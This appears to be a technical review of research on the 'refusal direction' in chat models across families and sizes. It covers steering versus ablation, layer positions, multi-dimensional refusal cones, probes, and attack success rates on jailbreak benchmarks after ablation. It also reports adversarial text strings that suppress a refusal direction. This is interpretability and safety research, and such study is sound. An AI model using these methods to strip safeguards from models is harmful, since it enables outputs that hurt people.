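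Size may not be the main factor. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5B to 70B, and found that many models did not improve and some got worse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that, across families, how cleanly the two sets of contrasting activations separate predicts steerability better than size does. That separation could differ between Llama 2 7B and 13B for reasons unrelated to size.

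### Why weaker steering does not mean harder ablation

Steering subtracts a fixed amount along the refusal direction, while ablation removes the entire component. Suppose a small and a large model differ only in that the large one's activations are three times as long. In the small model, harmful prompts have a component of 2 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the component exceeds 1. In the large model, the component is 6 and the threshold is 3. Subtracting 2 brings the small model's component to 0, so it complies, but leaves the large model's at 4, so it still refuses. Ablation brings both to 0, so both comply. Steering at a fixed strength therefore makes the large model look resistant, even though refusal is one-dimensional and equally easy to ablate in both models.

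Ali's team also changed only one layer at a time, so later layers could write the refusal signal back, whereas Arditi and colleagues prevented this by removing the direction at every layer. Even if later computation does overwhelm a steering vector in larger models, ablation could still be just as effective.

The directions may also differ. Ali's vector comes from contrasting two answers to the same harmful question, and Arditi's from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Ali's may therefore mostly represent having chosen to refuse, and Arditi's having recognised a request as harmful. So Ali's results neither support nor contradict Arditi's finding that ablation worked about as well on Qwen 72B as on Qwen 7B.

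## Which layers carry the refusal direction in shallow and deep models

Arditi and colleagues and Ali and colleagues both searched layer by layer, so their results also show where in each network they could best control refusal. That position seems to depend more on model family than on size. Neither a fixed layer number nor a fixed relative depth fits the data well. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80, so a direction found at layer 12 of the small model would appear at layer 12 of the large one under the first pattern and at layer 30 under the second.

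### The layer selected in each model

The table lists the layer from which Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction in each of their 13 models, the total number of layers, and the relative depth. The last three rows are newer models. The layers for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 come from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which used the same selection procedure, and the layer for Qwen3 comes from *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*.

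| Family | 1.8–2B | 6–9B | 13–14B | 34B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15 of 24 (0.63) | 17 of 32 (0.53) | 23 of 40 (0.58) | – | 62 of 80 (0.78) |
| Yi | – | 20 of 32 (0.63) | – | 37 of 60 (0.62) | – |
| Gemma | 10 of 18 (0.56) | 14 of 28 (0.50) | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 | – | 14 of 32 (0.44) | 26 of 40 (0.65) | – | 21 of 80 (0.26) |
| Llama 3 | – | 12 of 32 (0.38) | – | – | 25 of 80 (0.31) |
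| Llama 3.1 | – | 11 of 32 (0.34) | – | – | – |
| Gemma 2 | – | 23 of 42 (0.55) | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 | – | 16 of 36 (0.44) | – | – | – |

In all five of Arditi's model families, the refusal direction comes from a higher-numbered layer in the largest model than in the smallest. That layer number rises roughly in proportion to the model's depth only in Yi, where the larger model has 1.88 times as many layers and its direction comes from a layer 1.85 times as deep. The largest Llama 2 model has 2.5 times as many layers as the smallest, but its direction comes from a layer only 1.5 times as deep. In Qwen, the layer number grows faster than the total number of layers. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, therefore rises from the smallest to the largest model in Qwen, stays about level in Yi and falls in the other three families. Within Llama 2, it is much higher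 in the 13B model than in the 7B or 70B.

Qwen 72B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B each have 80 layers and nearly the same number of parameters, but their refusal directions come from layers 62, 21 and 25, respectively. This suggests that size and depth alone don't determine the layer.

Some of this could be noise in the search, but the position in the 8B Llama models is fairly repeatable. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* also puts the peak for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 11. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, a write-up of experiments on seven small chat models, the strongest direction came from layer 9.

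The positions in the largest models are less certain, because two of them only just satisfied the selection rules. Arditi's team excluded the last fifth of the layers, which in Qwen 72B means layer 64 onward, and selected a direction from layer 62. The best direction might have come from a later layer if the rules had allowed it. In Llama 3 70B, the selected direction narrowly met the requirement that adding it must induce refusal. With the direction added, the average log-odds of refusal on harmless instructions were 0.126, equivalent to a probability of about 53%, compared with log-odds of 7.7 for Llama 3 8B. A slightly stricter threshold would have moved the 70B entry to another layer or token.

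Model families may differ in where the refusal direction sits because each model inherits the position from pre-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* applied the selection procedure to Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and in its final form, and got layer 11 each time. For Gemma 2 9B, it got layer 23 both before and after post-training. Post-training can still affect which layers are involved. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares several ways of teaching models to refuse, and after one of them, Qwen3-8B's refusal signal and its effect on behaviour both peaked in layers 31 to 35 of 36.

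### Adding the direction at three depths

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compared layer depths in several newer model families that come in multiple sizes. They computed each model's refusal direction at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, added it at the same depth, and counted how many of 64 harmless prompts the model then refused. They tried five strengths, each a multiple of the typical activation length at that layer. Scaling the strengths this way largely avoids the unequal strengths that may have affected Ali's comparison. The table gives the highest refusal rate across the five strengths, in percent.

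| Model | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 50 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 63 |

As models get larger, the layers where the refusal direction works shift later in Qwen2.5 and earlier in Gemma 2. In Qwen2.5, intervening in the middle of the network works at 7B, but at 72B only the later position still works. In Gemma 2, intervening at the early position has almost no effect at 2B but makes the model refuse every prompt at 27B. Llama has no steady trend with size. The 8B model responds to intervention at the early position, while the 1B and 70B models respond best in the middle.

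Three depths are too few to locate a peak, and where two depths both reach 100%, we can't tell which is better. Armstrong and colleagues also ran the 70B and 72B models compressed to 4 bits, which might have changed their behaviour slightly. Still, the late position in the largest Qwen models looks real, because Arditi used a different search and found the direction for the first-generation Qwen 72B at a relative depth of 0.78.

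The Llama results also suggest that the best layer depends on whether the direction is added or ablated. Adding the direction to Llama 3.1 70B worked much better at 50% of the model's depth than at 25%. In Llama 3 70B, Arditi et al.'s best direction for ablation came from 31% depth, and adding it there barely induced refusal.

### The best steering layers in Llama 2

Ali and colleagues found steering most effective at a relative depth of about 0.4, which is around layer 13 at 7B, 16 at 13B and 32 at 70B. Arditi's directions for the same models don't scale with depth in this way. They came from layers 14, 26 and 21, which is close to Ali's layer at 7B but about ten layers later at 13B and eleven earlier at 70B. The studies computed their vectors from different prompts and intervened differently, so 0.4 may apply only to Ali's kind of steering.

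Ali's team also compared the best layer for adding the vector with the best layer for subtracting it. These layers were two apart at 7B, one apart at 13B and the same at 70B. The team suggested that deeper models may separate features more finely across their layers, which could let researchers steer them more precisely.

Three models are too few to show that the gap shrinks with model size. If the gap had nothing to do with size, three different values would still fall in decreasing order one time in six. The gaps are also small compared with the noise between neighbouring layers. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, ablating the direction from layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B produced 80% compliance, while the directions from layers 10 and 11 produced 34% and 57%. And if Ali's test set was as small as Panickssery's, one or two changed answers could move a peak by a layer.

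### Extraction, intervention and decision layers

"The refusal layer" can mean the layer where a direction is easiest to extract, the layer where intervening works best, or the layer that determines whether the model refuses. A toy model with ten layers shows how these can differ. Its residual stream has two coordinates, both 0 for harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt, layer 4 writes 2 to the first coordinate. If the first coordinate exceeds 1, layer 6 writes 3 to the second, which makes the model apologise. Layers 7, 8 and 9 each add 1 to the second coordinate if it is positive.

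- Extraction is easiest after layer 9. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts is 2 after layer 4, 3.6 after layer 6 and 6.3 after layer 9.
- Intervention works after layer 4 or 5. Setting the first coordinate to zero at either point prevents the refusal, but doing so after layer 6 is too late.
- The decision happens in layer 6.

A direction extracted after layer 9 is also a poor estimate of the direction layer 6 uses. The mean difference after layer 9 is (2, 6), or (0.32, 0.95) at unit length. Removing that direction once, after layer 4, changes a harmful prompt's activation from (2, 0) to (1.8, −0.6). The first coordinate still exceeds 1, so the model refuses.

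Arditi and colleagues took each direction from one layer but ablated it at every layer. Their layer numbers therefore show where a useful direction can be found, but not where removing it matters. But they required that adding the direction at its source layer induce refusal, so the source layer can't be too late to affect the output.

Other methods choose layers by how well their activations separate. *EmoRSS* (2026) trains a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the activations at each layer and picks the layer where it best distinguishes refusal from compliance. *COSMIC* (2025) scores candidate directions using the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations point in the most different directions, but it does not establish which layers cause refusal. A direction can control refusal even when harmful and harmless activations are similar. In Gemma 2 27B, they stayed unusually similar,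 which *COSMIC* suggests could make a good direction very hard to extract. Yet Armstrong's direction made the same model refuse every harmless prompt at two of the three depths.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that decline questions about events after their training data ends. The probe separating refusals from wrong answers performed best in the deepest layers of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B (layer 28) and at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. But among six candidate refusal directions, how well a direction separated refusals from wrong answers did not predict how strongly it changed the output.

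*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces the order of events behind refusal in Qwen3-8B, using topics that are politically sensitive in China. The model detects the topic at layers 15 and 16. A single attention head at layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, helps to start the refusal, and heads at layers 22 and 23 amplify it. Refusal words first appear among the likely next tokens at layer 24 and consolidate at layers 34 and 35. The relative depth of refusal in this 36-layer model therefore ranges from 0.42 to 0.97, depending on which event counts as refusal.

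The gate head alone does not determine whether a model refuses. Frank silenced the equivalent head in Phi-4-mini, and the model still refused all 30 test prompts. Intervening on 26 heads across several layers reduced the number of refusals to 18.

### How the trend with size depends on the measure

Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, and the leading candidate for a gate was relatively deeper in the larger model every time. Its relative depth rose from 50% in Gemma 2 2B to 90% in Gemma 2 9B, from 47% in Qwen3 8B to 88% in Qwen3 32B, and from 89% in Qwen2.5 7B to 99% in Qwen2.5 72B. For Gemma 2, Armstrong found the opposite, with the larger models responding earlier.

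The two results may not conflict, because Frank looked for attention heads and Armstrong's team looked for places to add a direction. Frank's trend is weak evidence about gates. He checked only three models, each the smaller member of a pair, to confirm that later heads depend on the gate. In the larger models, the screening test could have picked out a late amplifier instead of a gate. The test also needs many prompts. Its candidate in Llama 3.2 3B moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the sample from 16 prompt pairs to 120.

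*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) studies concepts in general and looks for the layer where each one finishes forming in the Pythia models. The trend with model size depends on how that layer is defined. When a concept has several such layers, the average relative depth falls with model size if the shallowest is counted, but rises under two other conventions. Neither trend is steady, and the paper makes no claim about scale.

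Using the same layer numbers for every model size can also mislead. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) tests Qwen2.5 models by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Patching the 32B model at layers 16, 22 and 26 had no effect, which at first looked like a limit of the method. But layer 26 is only 41% of the way through the 64-layer 32B model, while it is almost at the end of the 28-layer 7B model. The paper also finds that patching releases an answer more easily than it restores a refusal, and this asymmetry still appeared in the hidden states at 32B.

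### One early decision or refusal across many layers

The position of refusal matters less if many layers take part, and *Refusal Structure Across Models* reports that small models differ in this respect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest directions come from layers 8 to 11 of 32, and the directions are nearly identical from about layer 15 onwards. *Refusal Structure Across Models* interprets this as an early decision that later layers carry forward. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the directions keep changing from layer to layer, and ablating the best one produced only 21% compliance in the 1B model and 15% in the 3B model.

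In a follow-up with 500 prompts, the same researcher removed the directions from the best three layers together. Compliance rose from 25% to 37% in the 1B model and from 26% to 34% in the 3B model. Refusal therefore seems more spread out in these two models than in the 8B model, the opposite of what we would expect if refusal spread as models grew. But the 8B model comes from an earlier release, so the difference may not be due to size. Armstrong's results are consistent with a weaker single direction in Llama 3.2 1B, where adding the direction made the model refuse at most half of the harmless prompts.

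The early-decision interpretation is uncertain because these experiments ablated each direction throughout the network. They show that the direction present at layer 9 matters, but the model could act on it at layer 9 or several layers later. To find out where, researchers have to ablate the direction at only some layers.

In the discussion that followed their forum post, a member of Arditi's team reported ablating the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B from later and later starting layers. Removing it mattered mainly between layers 14 and 17 of 24, and ablating it at only those four layers worked about as well as ablating it everywhere. This is the most direct evidence here of where a model uses its refusal direction, but it comes from a single small model.

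A practitioner in the same discussion got a different result with first-generation Qwen and Qwen2.5 models. Ablating one to three layers had little effect, and it took seven or more to match ablating the whole network. The practitioner always centred the range on the layer that supplied the direction, so a narrow range could have missed the layers that use it. Later layers may also have restored the signal after a short ablation. Seven layers would be a quarter of Qwen2.5 7B, but the practitioner did not give the model sizes, so the result doesn't show whether larger Qwen models use the direction across more layers. Repeating the Qwen 1.8B experiment on each size in the family would show this.

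## How many directions control refusal in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

Arditi and colleagues kept one refusal direction per model, which left open how many other directions would have worked. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more in seven chat models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, and Llama 3 8B. In every model they found a region of directions that control refusal, and in Qwen2.5 the region seemed to have more dimensions in the larger models. If anything, this suggests that refusal gets easier to disable with size, because each direction in the region should disable refusal on its own.

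### Refusal cones

The region is a cone. A set of N directions, b₁ to b_N, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another, forms its edges, and the cone contains every mixture of them whose weights are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

In a refusal cone, every r should pass both of Arditi's tests, ablation and addition.

In a toy model whose residual stream has two coordinates, harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), harmful prompts sit at (5, 5), and the model refuses when the coordinates add up to more than 6. The directions b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1) form a two-dimensional refusal cone.

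- Ablating b₁ moves a harmful prompt to (0, 5). The sum is 5, so the model answers.
- Ablating the mixture (0.6, 0.8) moves a harmful prompt to (0.8, −0.6). The sum is 0.2, so the model answers.
- Adding any direction in the cone to a harmless prompt, at a length of 7, gives a sum of at least 7, so the model refuses.
- The direction (0.8, −0.6) has a negative weight and lies outside the cone. Ablating it moves a harmful prompt to (4.2, 5.6). The sum is 9.8, so the model still refuses.

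But refusal in this model depends only on the sum of the coordinates, and therefore on the single direction (0.71, 0.71). The edges of the cone work because they overlap with that direction. Ablating b₁ cuts the sum from 10 to 5, which is too low to trigger a refusal. So a cone shows that many directions are each sufficient to control refusal, but the model may still use only one.

The number of dimensions also depends on how far harmful prompts are above the refusal threshold. If N perpendicular directions surround a single refusal direction evenly, ablating any one of them removes 1/N of the signal. With three directions, 67% remains. The toy model refuses when more than 60% remains, so it has no three-dimensional cone of this kind. A model that refused only above 85% would have a five-dimensional cone, because ablating one of five directions leaves 80%. Two models could therefore have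 cones with different numbers of dimensions while refusing by the same one-dimensional mechanism.

### What the search rewards

Instead of averaging activations, Wollschläger and colleagues start from random directions and improve them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce a penalty called the loss. The model's own weights stay fixed. The loss has three parts, each of which rewards one kind of behaviour:

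- the model answers harmful requests when the direction is absent
- the model refuses harmless requests when the direction is added
- the model treats harmless requests as usual when the direction is absent

The third part uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

Here p is the probability that the unmodified model gives to a token, q is the probability after ablation, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If p is 0.9 for one token and 0.1 for another, and q is 0.5 for both, the divergence is 0.37. It is 0 when ablation leaves every probability unchanged. To find a cone instead of a single direction, the researchers apply the same losses to the cone's edges and to random mixtures of them.

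The first two parts need example answers and refusals as targets. The researchers produced these with each model's difference-in-means direction, ablating it to get answers and adding it to get refusals. They were therefore searching for other ways to get the outputs that this direction already gives, and they acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may keep them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

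For single directions, the search did about as well as difference-in-means. The table shows scores on JailbreakBench, in percent, for Qwen2.5.

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | No intervention | Difference-in-means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 8.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 4.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

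Ablating one direction had more effect in the larger models. Part of the increase is probably because larger models are better at answering, since the judge comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how useful a harmful answer is. A small model that agrees to help but answers badly gets a low score. Even so, the table shows no sign that refusal gets harder to ablate between 1.5B and 14B.

Steering didn't weaken with model size either. Subtracting the difference-in-means direction at one layer gave scores of 55.0%, 54.9%, 71.0% and 66.6% from the smallest model to the largest. Unlike Ali and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues set the steering strength in each model to the length of its difference in means, so steering was stronger in models with a larger gap between harmful and harmless activations.

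The optimised directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than the difference-in-means directions did. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one difference-in-means candidate passed Arditi's selection rules, so it was used by default.

### Cones at four sizes

To score a cone, the team sampled 256 directions from it uniformly at random and ablated each one separately on JailbreakBench, which gave 256 attack success rates per cone. The lowest rates matter most, because ablating any direction in a refusal cone should suppress refusal.

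Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In Qwen2.5, the lowest scores dropped considerably at every model size as the cones gained dimensions, and they dropped faster in the smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that larger models "appear to support" higher-dimensional cones. They compare the sizes in box plots, without a statistical test of the difference.

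The trend is clearest for ablation. Nearly all directions from the cones caused refusal when added to harmless prompts, at every model size and even in the higher-dimensional cones. The number of dimensions counted in a model's cone therefore depends on whether the test is ablation or addition.

The number of directions also depends on how much failure one accepts. The paper lists Gemma 2 2B among the models with cones of up to five dimensions, but also reports that this model's lowest scores fell sharply at the fifth dimension and suggests that the model doesn't support a cone that large. In another test, the team sampled several directions for each prompt and counted the best result. Attack success in Gemma 2 2B rose with each added dimension up to the fourth and then levelled off.

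These counts are lower bounds in the sense that a fifth direction may exist even if the search fails to find one, and searching in more dimensions is harder. The team also saw large differences between runs when training some of their other directions.

### Does width explain the trend?

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream leaves room for more perpendicular directions that control refusal. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B. But width can't fully explain the number of directions, since five directions take up only 0.3% of the smaller model's dimensions.

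A more plausible version of the idea is that features are more crowded in smaller models. Many researchers think that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap, and a narrower stream forces more overlap. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√width, which is 0.026 at 1.5B and 0.014 at 14B. In the narrower model, a fifth refusal direction would be more likely to disturb something unrelated, which the third part of the loss penalises. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

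Four models from one family are not enough to show whether width or parameter count explains the trend, because both increase at every step. Qwen2.5 7B has fewer layers than the 3B model, so if its refusal cones remain more effective as dimensions are added, as the paper's description of the trend implies, greater depth isn't the reason.

Several things other than width could produce the same plots:

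- **Starting level.** One direction scores 53.5% at 1.5B and 75.7% at 14B. If a direction counted only when it scored above 50%, the smaller model could lose almost nothing before failing, while the larger one could lose 25 points.
- **Training targets.** The difference-in-means direction worked less well at 1.5B, and the search learned from answers produced by ablating it. If more of those answers were evasive or poor, the search had worse examples to learn from in the smallest model.
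- **Refusal threshold.** If harmful prompts sit closer to the threshold in larger models, directions with less overlap would be enough to stop refusal, as in the toy model.

Researchers could check the first two explanations by comparing each cone with the same model's one-dimensional score and by training all four models on targets of similar quality. Comparing two models with equal width but different parameter counts would test the width explanation more directly.

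### Why perpendicular directions can still affect each other

If two directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v from an activation x leaves its component along r unchanged:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x, because r·v = 0

This holds only at the moment of ablation, because later layers read the altered activation and may write a different amount of r. In the earlier ten-layer toy model, ablating the first coordinate after layer 4 stops layer 6 from writing to the second, even though the two coordinates are perpendicular.

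Wollschläger and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter property than perpendicularity, called representational independence, which two directions have if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

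They then added a loss that penalises any such change and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, but all reduced refusal far more than random directions did.

A direction that stops refusal while leaving the difference-in-means direction undisturbed is better evidence for several refusal mechanisms than the cones are, because it must work in some way other than weakening the signal along that direction. In the two-coordinate toy model, by contrast, ablating b₁ works only because it weakens the signal along (0.71, 0.71), so the two directions are not independent.

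Two further experiments on Gemma 2 2B support this. Attack success rose with each independent direction added to the set being ablated, and sets of four or more beat difference-in-means, though further gains were small. Ablating difference-in-means directions from several layers together brought no improvement. The team also searched for text strings that would suppress the first independent direction when attached to a harmful request. The strings they found did suppress it, so input text can also affect this direction. With these strings attached, the model answered 36% of the time, about as often as when the direction was ablated.

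It still took four independent directions to outperform one difference-in-means direction, which suggests one dominant mechanism and several weaker ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes another group's similar finding for Llama 3 8B, where one direction governed refusal and smaller perpendicular ones, such as one for role-play, modified it. The directions are only approximately independent, because the loss covers just the first 90% of layers. The combined test used one small model, so it can't show whether larger models have more independent mechanisms.

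### How many directions researchers have to remove

A cone's dimension measures how many directions can each control refusal alone, so a higher dimension means more ways to disable refusal. Researchers can also count how many directions they have to remove together before the model stops refusing. This count can rise while the cone's dimension falls, or the reverse. If they have to remove several, the model has refusal signals that can substitute for one another.

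*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* measures the second quantity in four sizes of Qwen3 and, for comparison, in Qwen2.5 7B. It ranks directions by how strongly a classifier's judgement of whether a prompt is harmful varies along them. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Model | No ablation | Difference-in-means | Top direction | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
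| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |

Ablating one direction had much less effect in the larger Qwen3 models. This trend with size is stronger than the one Arditi found in the first Qwen generation or Wollschläger's team found in Qwen2.5. Some of the drop in effect from 1.7B to 4B may come from the smallest model's fragility, because ablating random directions raised its attack success from 22% to 45% but did not reduce refusal in the larger models.

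The number of directions needed to pass 50% also seems to grow, from one at 4B to three at 8B. Five weren't enough at 14B, so the number for that model is unknown. It may spread refusal over many more directions, or the method may have missed the right ones. The 14B model also lost accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU after ablation, which the paper can't explain. The paper's suggestion that larger models use more dimensions therefore rests mainly on the step from 4B to 8B.

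The extra directions are not equivalent to the first. Ablating only the others worked much less well. When added to harmless prompts in Qwen3 8B, the top direction caused refusal, the second caused some refusals before the output turned to nonsense, and the remaining three had little or no effect. By the standard for a cone, which requires every direction to work in both tests, Qwen3 8B would have one refusal direction or perhaps two, even though researchers had to remove three to pass 50%.

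Size can't explain all of these differences either. Difference-in-means reached 65% in Qwen2.5 7B and 7% in Qwen3 8B, which is nearly the same size but one generation newer. That gap is almost as large as the one between Qwen3 1.7B and 14B.

The study also adapted Wollschläger's cone search, removing all the directions it found at once. In Qwen2.5 7B, attack success was 67% with one direction removed and 72% with three or five, so one direction accounted for nearly all of the effect. Qwen2.5 7B was the only Qwen2.5 model in the comparison, and the cone search wasn't run at 14B for lack of computing power. The results therefore don't show whether cones grow with model size within Qwen2.5.

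*SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) covers two more pairs of model sizes. It compares one difference-in-means direction with the best combination of two to seven directions on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Arditi used.

| Model | One direction (%) | Best combination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 81.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1 | 93.7 |
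| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0 | 96.0 |

In both pairs, a single direction worked less well in the larger model. Adding directions improved results by about 17 or 18 points in the larger model and 6 or 7 in the smaller one. The single-direction gaps between the models are 1.4 standard errors in the first pair and 2.4 in the second, treating the samples as independent. The gains are harder to compare because a model that starts lower has more room to improve, and because the combinations came from a search that wasn't run for the single direction.

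The single-direction figures also vary with the method used to find the direction. In Gemma 2 9B, Piras and colleagues got 38.9% with difference-in-means, 91.8% with one direction found by Wollschläger's method, and 96.3% with their best combination of directions. A better single direction therefore closed nearly all of the gap between difference-in-means and the combination. For Llama 2 7B, they got 0% with one direction and say they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi's team had reported.

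Poor estimates can make the count of refusal directions too high. In the earlier toy model with harmful prompts at (5, 0), ablating the poorly estimated direction (0.6, 0.8) left the first coordinate just above the refusal threshold of 3. Ablating a second poor estimate, (0.6, −0.8), lowers it to 0.9, and refusal stops. Someone running this experiment would conclude that two directions were necessary, although the model has only one. Piras and colleagues found that many of their directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the single direction. They interpret this as a curved region of related refusal directions, but partly overlapping estimates of a single direction would show similar alignment.

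### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

Some of the extra directions may correspond to different reasons for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The kinds range from hate speech and crime to unclear questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Directions for different kinds were much less similar than directions computed from different samples of the same kind, which had cosine similarities of about 0.95 or higher, so the differences between kinds aren't just sampling noise.

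In the main steering results, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Any two directions look alike when the model refuses nearly everything, so the comparison at weaker steering strengths is more informative. At those strengths, refusals of both kinds of request still rose together for every direction, though the directions for unclear questions and missing abilities took effect slightly more gradually.

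The wording of the refusals differed more. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all its refusals cited its limitations as an AI. With the direction for requests for help with crimes, 88% cited safety or ethics. The number of refusal directions may therefore partly reflect how many ways a model phrases its refusals. This would fit Labunets's finding that training on more varied refusal openings raises the stable rank even when model size stays the same.

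The directions differed more clearly when the paper ablated each one and tested the models on a mixed set of harmful prompts that they normally refuse. In Gemma, no direction computed from just one kind turned more than 14.1% of the refusals into answers, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. The mixture direction turned 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen.

Geometry can explain some of this. If 11 directions all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, ablating one removes 25% of the signal along each of the others. Their average has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with each, so ablating it removes about 55% along every one. A single direction can therefore have a broad effect even when the activations contain many distinct ones. The paper reaches a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features.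 The kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each also had features of its own.

Some of the ablation results are hard to reconcile. Ablating the safety direction reportedly made safety refusals collapse, but in Gemma it turned only 1.8% of refusals in the mixed set into answers. Requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities still drew refusals 30% to 50% of the time after the ablation.

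The number of dimensions also differs between correct and mistaken refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* needed more principal components to describe refusals of harmless requests than refusals of harmful ones. Ablating the ordinary refusal direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but had less effect on the mistaken refusals. The mistaken refusals came from tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and their activations stayed close to those of other prompts for the same task. Some of the extra components may therefore describe differences between tasks rather than how the model decides to refuse.

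Neither study compares model sizes, since all four models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, but suggests that their richer or more redundant circuitry might separate directions that act alike in smaller models.

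## Reading and disabling the refusal decision in models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

A probe looks for activations that predict what a model does, whereas the search for refusal cones looked for directions that change it. In a July 2026 preprint, Kwon, an independent researcher, used probes to compare how easily the choice between refusing and answering can be read in four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 7B. Kwon also disabled parts of a 1.5B and a 14B model to test whether refusal depended on any single part, and concluded that refusal is distributed in nearly every model tested. The component tests support a narrow version of that conclusion, but the probe results support it less well.

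### Harmful requests that a model refuses or answers

Chat models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, which leaves too few answered requests to compare with the refused ones. Kwon got around this by writing the first few neutral words of each response and letting the model continue. Kwon adjusted this opening for each model to get a usable mix of refusals and answers. Qwen2.5 1.5B then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Since every request was harmful and every response had the same opening, the two groups differ mainly in what the model did.

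Kwon tried two methods of telling the two groups apart. The first was difference-in-means, the mean activation on refused requests minus the mean on answered ones. Kwon computed it at every layer for each of the first four generated tokens, 116 combinations in the 1.5B model, and kept the best one. The second was a full linear probe, which learns a weight for each coordinate of the residual stream.

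Each method gives every request a score, and the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two refused requests score 3 and 2, and two answered ones score 2.5 and 1, the refused request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

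### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

| Model | Refused / answered | Best single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28 / 22 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41 / 29 | 0.727 | 0.848 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 / 33 | 0.633 | 0.696 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 / 18 | 0.847 | 0.942 | 0.095 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 27 / 23 | 0.829 | 0.805 | −0.024 |

From the smallest Qwen model (0.5B) to the largest (7B), the AUC of the best single direction rises from 0.76 to 0.85 and that of the full probe from 0.84 to 0.94. Both methods do worst at 3B, so the rise isn't steady. By a standard approximation, these AUCs have standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.09, so the rise is only about 1 standard error for the single direction and 1.6 for the full probe.

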